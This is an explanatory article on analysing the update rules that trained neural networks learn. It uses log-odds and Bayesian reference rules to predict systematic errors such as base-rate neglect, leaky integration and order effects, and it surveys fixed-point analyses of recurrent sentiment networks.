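# Analysing the update rules that neural networks learn, to find their systematic failures

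## What a learned update rule is

In many tasks, a neural network receives its evidence in pieces. A language model reads a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and a network that tracks a moving object receives one noisy position after another. To do well, the network has to keep some information from earlier pieces and revise it when the next piece arrives. The way it revises that information is its update rule. Programmers don't specify this rule. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, until its predictions are good. The weights are then fixed, and the rule they implement is the learned update rule. Researchers try to recover these rules because a rule's form can show in advance which inputs will cause the network to make errors.

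A belief state is the set of probabilities a system currently assigns to the possible values of an unknown quantity, given the evidence so far. "Belief" is a technical term here and doesn't imply conviction or awareness. *Emergence of belief-like representations through reinforcement learning* (Hennig, Romero Pinto and colleagues, 2023) uses "belief state" for the probability of each hidden state of an environment given everything observed, calculated by Bayes' rule. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) uses it in nearly the same way. A belief state in this narrower sense is correct by definition, so a study of errors needs the wider sense defined first, in which a network's belief state can be wrong.

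An update rule is the function f that turns the current belief state b(t) and a new observation x(t) into the next belief state:

b(t+1) = f(b(t), x(t))

Hennig and colleagues point out that correct Bayesian beliefs obey an equation of this form, and so does the internal state of any recurrent neural network. A person who knows how the environment works can derive f for the Bayesian beliefs, whereas training sets the network's f. In *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks*, Ji-An, Benna and Mattar (2025) distinguish between the variables that change from trial to trial and the parameters that specify how they change. Belief is one of the variables, and the parameters specify f, so a language model can revise its answer in the middle of a conversation without any change to its weights.

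The term "learned update rule" also has an older use, for rules that train other networks. In *Learning to learn by gradient descent by gradient descent*, Andrychowicz, Denil and colleagues (2016) replaced the hand-designed formula for adjusting a network's weights with the output of a second, trained network. Such a rule changes a set of weights and need not involve any belief about the world.

### Evidence on the log-odds scale

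Suppose an unknown fact has two possible values, A and B, and a source reports on it. Each report is correct with probability 0.8, and the reports are independent given the true value. A report of A is four times as likely if A is true as if B is true (0.8 against 0.2), so Bayes' rule multiplies the odds on A by 4 after each report of A.

Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition. The log-odds of a probability p is L = log(p/(1−p)), which is zero at p = 0.5, positive above it and negative below. On this scale Bayes' rule reads

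L(t+1) = L(t) + log [P(x | A) / P(x | B)]

and each report of A adds log 4 = 1.386 (natural logarithm), while each report of B subtracts the same amount.

| Reports so far | Log-odds of A | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0.5 |
| A | 1.386 | 0.80 |
| A, A | 2.773 | 0.941 |
| A, A, A | 4.159 | 0.985 |
| A, B | 0 | 0.5 |

The three steps are identical in log-odds. In probability they are 0.30, 0.141 and 0.043, which could suggest that the reports were becoming weaker evidence. The main reason for working in log-odds is that a correct rule for independent evidence becomes a constant step, so departures from it are easy to spot.

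The quantity that each report adds is called the "weight of evidence", a name that the commentary *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* traces to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. *Normative evidence weighing and accumulation in correlated environments* (Tardiff, Kang and Gold, 2025) describes how Alan Turing and his colleagues used it against the Enigma cipher. It also appears in recent work on large language models (LLMs). *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) treats the examples in a prompt as evidence whose total, in log-odds, grows more slowly than the number of examples. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) models the log-odds between two candidate answers as their earlier value multiplied by a weight, plus a term for the new evidence. Bayes' rule is the special case where the weight is 1.

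Plain addition is correct only for some sources, though. The Bayesian reference is the update that Bayes' rule prescribes for the process that generates the data, so it depends on that process. *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments* (Glaze, Kable and Gold, 2015) derives the reference for a fact that can flip between two values, with a fixed probability H of a flip at each step. Before adding the new evidence, the correct rule pulls the old belief towards even odds, because the fact may have flipped since the last report. The pull disappears at H = 0, which leaves plain addition, and is complete at H = 0.5, where only the latest report counts.

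Suppose H = 0.1 in the running example. One report of A gives 0.80 as before. The possibility of a flip then lowers this to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and a second report of A raises it to 0.919, compared with 0.941 if the fact were fixed. If the second report is B instead, the probability of A ends at 0.416, because the newer report deserves more trust. So a network that answers 0.919 after two agreeing reports may be exactly right or may be updating less than the evidence warrants, and the analyst has to know the process to tell which.

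### Where a network keeps its belief

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it rewrites at every step from the previous list and the new input, using the same weights each time. For the 0.8 source, the network would need only one number. It could add 1.386 for A, subtract 1.386 for B, and convert the total to a probability at the output. Trained networks rarely store the belief this simply. They may spread it over dozens of numbers that also encode other information, so an analyst usually has to fit a map from the hidden state to the probabilities. A good fit is weaker evidence that the network learned these beliefs than it seems, because Hennig and colleagues could partly read out correct beliefs even from untrained networks with random weights. The network's equations also describe how the whole hidden state changes, whereas f describes only how the belief changes.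 The two match only if nothing else in the hidden state affects later beliefs.

A transformer, the architecture behind today's large language models, builds a vector for every position in the text instead of keeping a single state that each new token overwrites. Each layer reads from these vectors, called the residual stream, and adds to them. Attention is the operation that carries information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, takes the weighted sum of vectors computed from them, and adds the result to the residual stream. After ten reports, the transformer can therefore compute its belief directly from all ten, without amending the belief it had after nine. *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a tension between Bayesian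 updating, which is recursive, and an architecture that works in parallel. An analyst can still describe the change in belief from one position to the next by a function f. But f is a summary of what the network does. No component has to compute it, and nothing in the architecture guarantees that the same f holds at every position.

Some recent systems keep the belief outside the network. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (Murphy, 2026) describes an LLM-based forecasting agent that stores a probability and a written summary of the evidence. The LLM rewrites both after each search. Anyone can read this belief state, but the rule that revises it is still hidden because each revision is a pass through the LLM.

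### What a qualitative description contains

"Qualitative" has its mathematical sense here. Since Henri Poincaré's work in the 1880s, mathematicians have studied where an equation's solutions go and where they settle, even when they cannot solve the equation. An analyst of update rules asks much the same questions before working out exact values.

An update rule is usually drawn as a phase portrait, which plots the change in belief against the current belief, with one curve for each kind of observation. Ji-An and colleagues draw such plots for very small networks fitted to the choices of animals and people, using the log-odds of choosing one action over another in place of a belief. For the 0.8 source and a fixed fact, the phase portrait of the Bayesian reference is two horizontal lines, at +1.386 for reports of A and −1.386 for reports of B.

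An analyst first checks the direction of the update. A report of A ought to raise the probability of A from every starting point, so a curve that crosses zero marks a region where evidence pushes the belief the wrong way. The analyst then checks the curvature, meaning how the size of the step depends on the current belief. In log-odds, the correct step is the same size at every belief, so a bend in the line means that the network reacts too weakly or too strongly over some range. In probabilities, even a perfect rule looks curved, because a report of A takes p to 4p/(1+3p), a step that is largest at p = 1/3 and shrinks to nothing near 0 and 1.

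A fixed point is a state that a given input leaves unchanged. Under repeated reports of A, the reference has no fixed point short of certainty, because each report raises the log-odds by 1.386. If a network's curve falls to zero at, say, L = 3, its belief stalls at 0.953 however many reports follow. When a step brings no report, the reference leaves the belief where it is, so every belief is a fixed point of the empty input. A recurrent network can reproduce this with a line attractor, which is a line of hidden states that are all fixed points, or nearly so. The network can store a running total as a position along this line.

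If A and B play equal parts in the task, the update rule should be symmetric. The curve for B should then be the curve for A flipped vertically and horizontally, and two opposite reports should cancel. The portrait is valid only if the network's memory of earlier reports affects the update solely through its current belief. If two histories bring a network to the same belief but the same next report then moves that belief by different amounts, the change depends on something other than b and x, and no single curve can describe it.

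### From a rule to a predicted failure

A systematic failure is an error that recurs in a describable class of inputs, and averaging repeated answers does not remove it. Averaging does remove much of the random scatter in a network's answers. For example, an LLM asked the same question several times may give probabilities that vary between 0.76 and 0.83. Now suppose the second report in the running example is a copy of the first. The correct belief stays at 0.80, but a network that adds the two reports as if they were independent arrives at 0.941, and it will overshoot on every copied report. Tardiff and colleagues give the exact correction for pairs of normally distributed measurements with correlation ρ. Such a pair provides 1/(1+ρ) times as much evidence as it would if the two measurements were independent. An observer who ignores the correlation therefore errs in a predictable direction,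 updating too far when ρ is positive and not far enough when it is negative.

Under-reaction means moving a belief less than the evidence warrants, and over-reaction means moving it more. A hypothetical network that under-reacts can illustrate the method's five steps.

1. Obtain the belief. The analyst presents sequences of reports and records the probability after each one, either from the network's output or from its internal state. The imaginary network gives 0.667 after one report of A and 0.80 after two.
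2. Recover the rule. This can mean working from the network's equations, plotting the measured changes, or fitting a surrogate model, a simpler model that reproduces the network's behaviour and that the analyst inspects in its place. The portrait in this case shows two flat lines at +0.693 and −0.693.
3. Compare it with a reference. The Bayesian lines lie at ±1.386, so the network gives each report half its proper weight, whatever the current belief.
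4. Predict a failure. From even odds the network still favours the right answer after every sequence of reports, and it is exactly right at 0.5 when two reports conflict, so a test that counted correct answers would find nothing amiss. The trouble appears when the network starts from a lopsided belief. From 0.3, one report of A should lift the belief to 0.632, but the network reaches only 0.462 and favours B. The same reversal should occur from any starting belief between 0.2 and 0.333, with a mirror-image band between 0.667 and 0.8 for reports of B.
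5. Test the prediction on inputs that played no part in recovering the rule, some inside the two bands and some outside. Errors inside and none outside would support the rule. Errors everywhere would count against it.

The last step can be done by behavioural testing or by intervention. In behavioural testing, the analyst checks the model's outputs on chosen inputs without looking inside the model. In an intervention, the analyst deliberately changes an internal state of the network and checks whether the output changes as the proposed rule predicts. In this example, the analyst would set whatever encodes the belief to its value for 0.3, supply one report of A, and check whether the output is 0.462.

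Interventions are worth the extra work when two different mechanisms would produce the same answers. *Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) studies one such case, in which an LLM picks up a hidden structure from its prompt. The LLM might be accumulating evidence about the structure, or it might be copying patterns from recent tokens. Both would produce the same output on many prompts, but accumulating evidence should cause errors when the evidence is misleading, while copying should cause them when the recent tokens are misleading.

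## How the shape of an update rule predicts errors

The imaginary network that gave every report half its proper weight took steps of the wrong size. Other faults change the slope of the curves in the phase portrait, the symmetry between them, or whether a single curve can describe the network. Each of these faults causes errors on particular inputs. The examples below still use a source that is right with probability 0.8, and the first ones assume that the fact never changes.

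### Weights on the prior and the evidence

A rule can misuse the belief it starts from, the new evidence, or both. Economists describe all of these cases with two weights:

log posterior odds = a × log prior odds + b × log likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on A before the new evidence, the posterior odds are the odds after it, and the likelihood ratio is P(x | A)/P(x | B). Bayes' rule has *a* = *b* = 1. The form goes back to *Bayes Rule as a Descriptive Model* (Grether, 1980), which tested a claim from psychology that people ignore base rates, meaning how common something is before any specific evidence is considered. The claim held for subjects who were inexperienced or had no financial incentive. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (Cheng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the standard name "base-rate neglect" for a value of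 *a* below 1. A value of *b* below 1 is conservatism, a form of under-reaction, and a value above 1 is over-reaction. Researchers have since measured such weights in large language models.

Suppose A has a prior probability of 0.1 and one report of A arrives. The prior odds are 1 to 9 and the report multiplies them by 4, so the correct belief in A is 4/13, or 0.308. With a = 0.5, the prior odds become 1 to 3 and the belief is 4/7, or 0.571, so the network favours A when it should favour B. From even odds, the same network makes no error on a single report, because the log prior odds are zero and multiplying them by a leaves them at zero. A test that starts every case from even odds and supplies one report will therefore miss base-rate neglect.

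Over-reaction can produce the same wrong answer. With a = 1 and b = 1.79, the belief in this example is again 0.571. To tell the two faults apart, the analyst can start each network at even odds and give it one report of A. The network that neglects base rates outputs 0.80, which is correct because such reports are right 80% of the time. The network that over-reacts outputs 0.923, so it favours the more likely side but is too confident.

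In a single update, the choice between A and B depends only on the ratio of a to b. If both weights are 0.5, the log-odds are half what they should be, so the network's probability is always on the correct side of 0.5 but too close to it. Counting correct answers therefore gives information only about the ratio of the weights, not their sizes. Errors in the two weights can also reinforce each other. *Fooling Yourself* (2026), a study of how narratives shape people's beliefs, estimated a weight below 1 on the old belief and a weight above the Bayesian value on informative signals. Both errors make the latest evidence count for too much relative to the old belief.

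Kharratzadeh and Shultz (2015), in *Neural Implementation of Probabilistic Models of Cognition*, show one way that base-rate neglect could arise. They built a neural network with separate modules for the prior and the likelihoods, then multiplied the prior module's connection weights by a factor below 1. The more they shrank these weights, the closer the prior probabilities came to being equal. Because they shrank the weights themselves, the result is evidence that this mechanism is possible, but not that training produces it.

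Conservatism also has an older definition that gives a different curve. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) studies a rule from the 1960s that moves the probability only a fraction γ of the way to the Bayesian answer. With γ = 0.5, a report of A or B moves a belief of 0.5 by 0.62 in log-odds. At a belief of 0.99, a report of A adds only 0.47, while a report of B subtracts 0.91. Grether's form with a = 1 and b below 1 would give equal steps at both beliefs. The two definitions nearly agree around even odds, so the analyst has to measure updates at beliefs close to certainty to tell which one fits.

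### Rules that leak

In a sequence of reports, each posterior becomes the next prior. A weight a below 1 then applies again at every step, and old evidence drains away. With a = 0.5 and b = 1 the rule is

L' = 0.5L + evidence

where the evidence is ±1.386 per report, as before. The latest report counts in full, the one before it counts half, and the one before that a quarter.

Under repeated reports of A from even odds, the log-odds run 1.386, 2.079, 2.426, 2.599 and so on towards 2.773. That value is a fixed point, because there the rule loses 1.386 and gains 1.386 at each step. The corresponding probabilities are 0.80, 0.889, 0.919 and 0.931, and repeated agreement never takes the belief above 0.941. The Bayesian reference reaches 0.941 after two reports. In the phase portrait, the reference's lines are horizontal, while this rule's lines slope downwards and its line for A crosses zero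 at the ceiling of 2.773. For any leak of this kind, the ceiling is the evidence per report divided by 1 − a.

The leak also makes the order of the reports matter. For the sequence A, A, B, the log-odds go from 1.386 to 2.079 and then to 1.040 − 1.386 = −0.347. For B, A, A, they go from −1.386 to 0.693 and then to 0.347 + 1.386 = 1.733.

| Order of reports | Bayesian reference | Leaky rule |
|---|---|---|
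| A, A, B | 0.80 | 0.41 |
| A, B, A | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| B, A, A | 0.80 | 0.85 |

With two reports of A and one of B, the leaky network can end up favouring B. Presenting the same evidence in different orders exposes this without access to the network's internals. Cheng and colleagues ran such a test on large language models that played the court in criminal trials from the historical records of London's Old Bailey. The models received the evidence over three rounds, either starting with the items most favourable to conviction or in the reverse order. Without instructions on how to update, the models were partially invariant to the order.

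A network might instead discount a base rate once, at the start, and then add up the reports correctly. It would pass the order test and could reach any level of certainty, but a would still be below 1 on its first update. An estimate of a from single judgements therefore does not establish a leak. Time steps with no report can help distinguish the two. If the leak operates at every time step, a belief of 0.80 falls to 0.667 after one such step and to 0.586 after two.

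A ceiling does not prove that a rule leaks either. A rule could add evidence correctly until the log-odds reach 2.773 and then ignore further evidence for the same answer. Its belief would also stop at 0.941, but it would give the correct 0.80 for all three orders in the table. Its error appears in longer runs. After ten reports of A followed by three of B, this capped rule gives A a probability of 0.20, because it ignored the eight reports of A that arrived after the total had reached the cap. The reference still gives A a probability close to 1, because there are seven more reports of A than of B.

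### Unequal treatment of the two sides

Suppose A is good news, and a network gives a report of A its full weight, raising the log-odds of A by 1.386, while a report of B lowers them by only 0.693. The portrait is then asymmetric, and each pair of opposite reports adds 0.693 to the log-odds of A instead of cancelling. After ten reports of each kind, the network assigns A a probability of 0.999, while the reference probability is 0.5. A balanced sequence therefore exposes the error, which grows with the length of the sequence.

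The network can even become certain of the wrong answer. Suppose B is true, each report is correct with probability r, and s is the correct step for such a report. Each report then changes the log-odds of A by s × [(1 − r) − r/2] on average, which is positive when r is below 2/3. With the source that is right 80% of the time, the network still converges on B, but more slowly than it should. With a source that is right 60% of the time, more evidence makes it more confident of A.

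An asymmetry can also depend on the network's current belief. For example, reports that agree with the current leaning might count in full, while reports against it count half. The portrait is then still symmetric between A and B, but each curve jumps where the belief crosses 0.5. A two-report test separates this confirmation effect from a preference for good news. If good news counts more, the network gives A a probability of 0.667 whether the reports are A then B or B then A. If agreement counts more, the probability is 0.667 after A then B and 0.333 after B then A, because the first report determines which way the network leans.

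Estimating such asymmetries requires care when the rule also leaks. *Fooling Yourself* fits separate terms for signals of each sign, alongside the weight on the old belief. According to its analysis, those terms should not be interpreted alone, because a positive coefficient may only offset part of the pull towards even odds, in which case the belief does not move away from 0.5.

Another asymmetry is possible when a question has more than two possible answers, because the probability one answer loses need not all go to the other. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) gave eight language models cues that opposed their original answers to moral questions. In all eight, the original answer lost more probability than the cued answer gained, and the gap was concentrated in cases where the two answers were far apart. This is not necessarily an error, since evidence for an answer at one end of a scale may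 also support neighbouring answers. Judging whether it is an error requires a reference for how informative the cue was.

### Direction without amount

Some update rules depend on the direction of the evidence but not on its strength. Suppose a network starts at even odds and moves its log-odds by 1.386 for every report, whatever the source. It receives one report of A from a source that is right 95% of the time and two reports of B from sources that are right 60% of the time. The correct odds on A are 19 / (1.5 × 1.5), or 8.44 to 1, which is a probability of 0.894. The network adds one step and subtracts two, which gives A a probability of 0.20. A step of 1.386 is correct for a source that is right 80% of the time, so the network would make no error on tests that used only such sources.

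A related rule ignores the number of reports. If the network states the share of reports that favour A, it answers 0.667 both for four out of six and for forty out of sixty. For the 0.8 source, the correct probability depends on the difference between the counts. It is 0.941 for four against two and almost 1 for forty against twenty. The rule can also rank two samples in the wrong order. It gives 1 for three reports of A out of three and 0.6 for twelve out of twenty, but the correct probabilities are 0.985 and 0.996. Kahneman and Tversky (1972), in *A Judgment of Representativeness*, found that people's judgments depended on features such as a sample's proportion, and little or not at all on its size. At least one trained transformer also keeps track of which answer the evidence favours but not of how much evidence there is.

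### Responses that depend on more than the current belief

When a fact is fixed and has two possible values, A and B, and the reports about it are independent and of known reliability, the probability of A contains all the useful information from past reports. Two histories that lead to the same belief should therefore lead to the same response to the next report. Consider a network that gives a report half weight when it repeats the previous one. Its belief is 0.5 after either A, B or B, A, but a further report of A raises it to 0.80 after A, B and only 0.667 after B, A. The network will systematically under-react to streaks, so it gives 0.667 for A, A, B and the correct 0.80 for A, B, A. To detect this, the analyst has to bring the network to the same belief through different sequences of reports and then give it the same next report. A trained agent with a history effect would also fail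 this test.

History dependence is not always a fault, because a single number may not fully describe the belief state. Suppose the unknown is a coin's chance of landing heads, and every value from 0 to 1 starts out equally probable. The best estimate of that chance is 0.5 after one head and one tail, and also after ten of each. One more head should raise the estimate to 0.60 in the first case but only to 0.522 in the second, because the second estimate is based on more data.

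Foucault and Meyniel (2021), in *Gated recurrence enables simple and accurate sequence prediction*, studied a harder version, training recurrent networks to predict a series of ones and zeros whose underlying probability jumped to a new value at random times. Networks with 11 recurrent units achieved 99% of optimal performance, on a scale where chance is 0%. A leaky rule fell short of the optimum by five times as much, and a rule that always corrected its estimate by the same fraction of the latest error fell short by ten times as much. The networks changed that fraction from moment to moment, in a way that resembled the optimal solution around a jump. A phase portrait drawn from their predictions alone would show different steps at the same estimate, and in this task that spread is part of what makes the networks accurate.

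### When forgetting is correct

The leaky rule's errors are errors only because the fact in the example never changes. For a fact that flips with probability H before each report, the correct rule also pulls old beliefs towards even odds, by an amount that follows from Bayes' rule. If q was the probability of A after the last report, the probability that A is true now is (1 − H)q + H(1 − q), and the probability of B is Hq + (1 − H)(1 − q). The ratio of these two expressions gives the odds on A before the new report. Glaze and colleagues divide both expressions by H(1 − q), replace q/(1 − q) with e^L, and take logarithms. The result is the belief that the optimal rule carries over:

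ψ(L) = log[((1 − H)/H) × e^L + 1] − log[e^L + (1 − H)/H]

The new belief is ψ(L) plus the log likelihood ratio of the latest report. Near even odds, ψ(L) is approximately (1 − 2H)L, so the optimal rule leaks when H is between 0 and 0.5. As L grows, ψ(L) levels off at log((1 − H)/H), because even if A was certainly true a moment ago, the probability that it is still true is only 1 − H.

For H = 0.1, the rule keeps about 80% of a weak belief's log-odds and caps the carried-over belief at log 9 = 2.197, a probability of 0.90. With repeated reports of A, the belief after each report converges to a fixed point at 0.964. One report of B then lowers it to 0.629, and a second lowers it to 0.28. Two contrary reports are therefore enough to reverse the belief after any number of agreeing ones, which is right when flips are this common.

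The same curve fails in a stable world. After ten reports of A and two of B, the correct probability of A is 0.99998, but the rule built for H = 0.1 gives 0.28. Plain addition adjusts too slowly when the fact changes. If the fact flips after ten reports of A, plain addition needs ten reports of B to return to even odds. In *Individual differences in belief updating and phasic arousal*, 76.7% of participants in a task with a changing state did better than perfect summing, and 87.8% did better than relying on the last sample alone. The optimal rule remains a standard reference, and *Dissociable encoding of evolving beliefs and momentary belief updates* uses it to calculate the probability of a change after each sample.

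The leaky rule L' = 0.5L + evidence is much closer to optimal when H = 0.25, because the optimal rule then also keeps half of a weak belief. The optimal answers for A, A, B and B, A, A are 0.36 and 0.85, and the leaky rule gives 0.41 and 0.85. After a long run of agreement, the optimal belief settles at 0.904, so the leaky rule's 0.941 is slightly too confident, whereas it was far too cautious when the fact was fixed.

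A leaky rule that closely matches the optimal rule on one source may not match it on another. Glaze and colleagues point out that the leaky rule's cap rises in proportion to the strength of the evidence, whereas the optimal rule's cap depends only on H. With a source that is right 95% of the time, the leaky rule can carry over log-odds of up to 2.944, while the optimal rule for H = 0.25 carries over at most log 3 = 1.099. Changing the source's reliability therefore separates rules that look alike when the source is right 80% of the time.

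A network may also learn an update rule with the right form but the wrong value of H. Glaze and colleagues found this pattern in 48 people who judged which of two sources had produced each data point, in blocks with H between 0.05 and 0.95. The optimal form described their choices well, but the fitted values of H were biased towards 0.5. A typical person's fitted H rose by only 0.40 for each unit increase in the true H. Someone who overestimates a low H will discard too much old evidence while the source is stable, but will respond quickly when it changes.

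A reference can also mislead if it leaves out the true process. Bervoets and colleagues prove that an under-reacting rule can then predict better than Bayes' rule. Suppose an observer considers only two hypotheses, that each report has an 80% chance of being A or a 20% chance, when the true chance is 50%. The Bayesian log-odds never settle, and the observer spends long stretches nearly certain of one wrong hypothesis. A rule that moves only part of the way to the Bayesian answer, by a fraction that shrinks suitably with each report (1/n, for example), settles on an equal mixture of the two, so its prediction for the next report converges to the true 50%. Under-reacting is an error relative to the observer's assumptions here, but it improves the forecasts.

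The tests in this table use the 0.8 source and a fixed fact unless the entry gives another setting.

| Shape of the rule | Predicted error | Test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the prior below 1 | Neglects base rates and can favour the wrong side when the prior is lopsided | One report of A from priors of 0.1 and 0.5: only the first answer is wrong |
| Weight on the evidence below 1 | Under-reacts and stays too close to the prior | One report from even odds: the answer falls below 0.80 |
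| Weight on the evidence above 1 | Over-reacts and is too confident | One report from even odds: the answer exceeds 0.80 |
| Leak at every step | Stalls below certainty and favours recent reports | A long run of A; then A, A, B against B, A, A |
| Correct addition up to a cap | Discards agreement beyond the cap | Ten reports of A, then three of B |
| Larger steps for A than for B | Drifts towards A | Equal numbers of A and B, in longer and longer sequences |
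| Larger steps for agreement with the current belief | Gives the first report too much influence | A, B against B, A |
| Same step for strong and weak evidence | Lets weak reports outweigh a strong one | One report of A from a 0.95 source, two of B from 0.6 sources |
| Share of reports without their number | Fails to gain confidence as the sample grows | Four out of six against forty out of sixty |
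| Different steps from the same belief | Depends on the route, for example by under-reacting to streaks | Several routes to one belief, then the same report |
| Optimal curve for H = 0.1 in a stable world | Discards valid old evidence | Ten reports of A, then two of B |
| Plain addition in a changing world | Responds too slowly after a flip | A long run of A, then a flip to B |

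## Reading the rule from a recurrent network's equations

An analyst who has a trained recurrent network also has its complete update equation, h' = F(h, x), where h is the hidden state, x the input and h' the next hidden state. The equation is hard to read because h may contain hundreds of numbers and F mixes all of them at every step. In *Opening the Black Box* (2013), Sussillo and Barak proposed finding the hidden states that the update leaves unchanged, then describing how the network moves near them, where much simpler equations are a good approximation.

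### Fixed points and memory times

The analyst first holds the input constant, because a changing input would keep moving the state. Zero is a common choice, but the fixed points depend on the value chosen. Sussillo and Barak trained one network to produce sine waves at 51 frequencies, each set by a different constant input. They found a fixed point for each input value, and it existed only while the input had that value.

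The next step is to search for fixed points under that input. For a network that updates in steps, the quantity to minimise is

q(h) = ½|F(h, x) − h|²

which is half the squared distance the state moves in one step. It is zero only at a fixed point. A computer keeps the weights frozen and adjusts h until q is as small as possible. It repeats the search from many states that the network visited during its task, so that the results lie where the network actually operates. Letting the network run until it settles would find only stable fixed points, to which nearby states return. Minimising q also finds unstable ones, from which the state moves away in at least one direction, and slow points, where the state barely moves.

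Near a fixed point h*, a linear equation approximates the network:

h' − h* ≈ J(h − h*) + Bx

Here x is the departure from the held input. The matrix J contains the derivatives of F with respect to the hidden state, and B contains its derivatives with respect to the input. B determines how a new observation moves the state, and J determines how long the effect lasts.

The analyst finds the eigenvectors of J, the directions in which J only rescales a deviation. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue μ, so k steps multiply a deviation in that direction by μ^k. If |μ| is below 1, the deviation shrinks to about 37% of its original size after −1/ln|μ| steps, which is called the memory time. The memory time is about 100 steps for an eigenvalue of 0.99 and about 1.4 steps for 0.5. If μ is 1, the deviation never fades, and if |μ| is above 1, it grows and the fixed point is unstable. A network that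 adds up evidence therefore needs a direction with an eigenvalue very close to 1, and a line attractor provides one at every point along the line.

The optimal rule for a fact that flips with probability 0.1 is a simple example because its state is a single number, the log-odds. With no reports, the fixed point is at even odds and the eigenvalue is 0.8, which gives a memory time of 4.5 steps. With a constant stream of A reports from the 0.8 source, the fixed point moves to a probability of 0.964 for A, and the eigenvalue drops to 0.245, which gives a memory time of 0.7 steps. An analyst who looked only at the no-report case would miss how quickly this rule discards old evidence after a long run of agreeing reports.

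Sussillo and Barak also trained a network of 1,000 units to remember three bits, each of which a brief input pulse could set to +1 or −1. Starting from 600 states, their search found 26 fixed points. Eight were stable and stored the eight possible memories. Sixteen others were saddles, stable in every direction but one. When the researchers gradually increased the size of a pulse, the state passed closer to a saddle and finally crossed to a new memory. The saddle therefore marks a threshold, and the network would fail to register a pulse too weak to push the state past it, keeping the old memory instead. Sussillo and Barak aimed to explain how the network worked, but the same analysis can be used to find such failures.

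### Adding up the evidence of words

Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) applied the method to networks that process a review word by word and classify it as positive or negative (*Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*). They trained four types of recurrent network on each of three collections of reviews. One was a plain ("vanilla") network, in which each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the result. The other three (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN) have gates, which multiply one signal by another to control how much of the old state survives.

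Their main example was an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews. With the network's input set to zero, the search found about 500 approximate fixed points, which lay along a curve. The curve ran in the direction that the output layer reads, so the state's position along it corresponded to the network's log-odds that the review was positive. Words such as "amazing" pushed the state towards one end and words such as "horrible" towards the other, while neutral words had little effect. The researchers found much the same arrangement in the other networks, although the vanilla network trained on Yelp also had an unstable oscillation.

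The slowest direction had a memory time of about 1,000 tokens, and the next two about 100. The average Yelp review has about 175 words. A word at the start of such a review keeps about 84% of its effect in the slowest direction, by the formula above, so the network comes close to adding up the whole review. In a review of 1,000 words, the opening word would keep only 37%, and later words would count noticeably more because of the leak.

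A line is enough when there are two possible answers. *Interpretability of the Intent Detection Problem* (2026) uses the same approach for networks that classify what a user wants, and gives the general shape for N categories as a simplex with N − 1 dimensions, which is a triangle when there are three categories.

The rule that Maheswaranathan and colleagues recovered gives each word a weight and adds up the weights, regardless of order. A network that used only this rule would systematically fail on phrases such as "not bad", in which a negative word is evidence for a positive review. But the gated networks did better on Yelp than a "bag-of-words" classifier, which ignores word order. They scored between 95.1% and 95.8%, compared with 93.4% for the classifier. The researchers suspected that another mechanism handled negation. Their analysis explained most of the networks' success, but the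 failure it seemed to imply was a sign that the rule was incomplete.

They also tested how well the linear equations reproduce the LSTM. From each true state in a review, they calculated the next state using the equations at the nearest fixed point, and the error was around 10%. When they instead fed each calculated state back into the equations for many steps, the errors accumulated and classification became much worse. A linear model trained directly on the reviews was only around 3% less accurate than the LSTM, which suggests that the problem was the approximation rather than linear rules in general.

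### Switching between linear approximations

The standard method finds a collection of fixed points but doesn't specify which one to use for a given state. *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems* (Smith, Linderman and Sussillo, 2021) trains a recurrent network together with a second network that outputs a point for each state. A linear approximation then switches from point to point as the state changes. The training penalises points that are not fixed points, as well as differences between the linear approximation and the recurrent network. On a three-bit memory task, the approximation had much less error over whole trials than the standard method had when predicting one step at a time.

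Joint training also changes the network. When Smith and colleagues applied it to a GRU that had already learned the task, the arrangement of its fixed points changed. The method produces a network that is easier to interpret, but it doesn't necessarily explain a network that was trained without it.

The theory behind linearisation also does not cover perfect line attractors. Under the Hartman–Grobman theorem, a system behaves qualitatively like its linear approximation near a fixed point, provided that no eigenvalue has a magnitude of exactly 1, and a perfect line attractor has such an eigenvalue. Smith and colleagues note that fixed points outside the theorem have not seemed to cause major problems in practice. Researchers dispute whether the lines found in trained networks are real attractors.

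### How "not" and "very" change the update

Maheswaranathan and Sussillo (2020), in *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis*, found how recurrent networks process negation. They began with an artificial language whose words had values from −2 to 2. One modifier doubled the value of the next word, and another reversed the values of the next four. A GRU trained to track the total stored it on a line attractor. Each modifier pushed the state off the line for as long as the modifier applied, and during that time the same word had a different effect on the total.

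This is a useful kind of history dependence. For the same starting confidence that a review is positive, the word "bad" can raise or lower that confidence, depending on whether "not" came just before it.

The researchers had no list of modifiers for real reviews, so they measured how much each of the 10,000 most common words changed the matrix B, which determines the effect of the next word. Words with large effects included "not", "never", "very" and "definitely", and less obvious ones such as "zero", which matters before "stars". Two sideways directions accounted for 96.2% of the variation among the states that modifiers produced. Negating words lay on one side of the plane formed by these directions, and intensifying words lay on the other.

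The effects had average memory times of 2.6 tokens in one direction and 4.3 in the other. After ten tokens, even the slower effect has shrunk to about 10% of its initial size, so the network should misread sentences in which "not" applies to a word much further on. Maheswaranathan and Sussillo compared these times with linguists' estimates of how far a negation usually reaches and found that they agreed, but they did not test the network on negations that reach further.

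They tested the mechanism by removing the sideways component from the hidden state at every step. The network still added up the values of words but no longer responded to modifiers, and its accuracy fell about as far as it did when they shuffled the words. Removing the same number of random directions had almost no effect.

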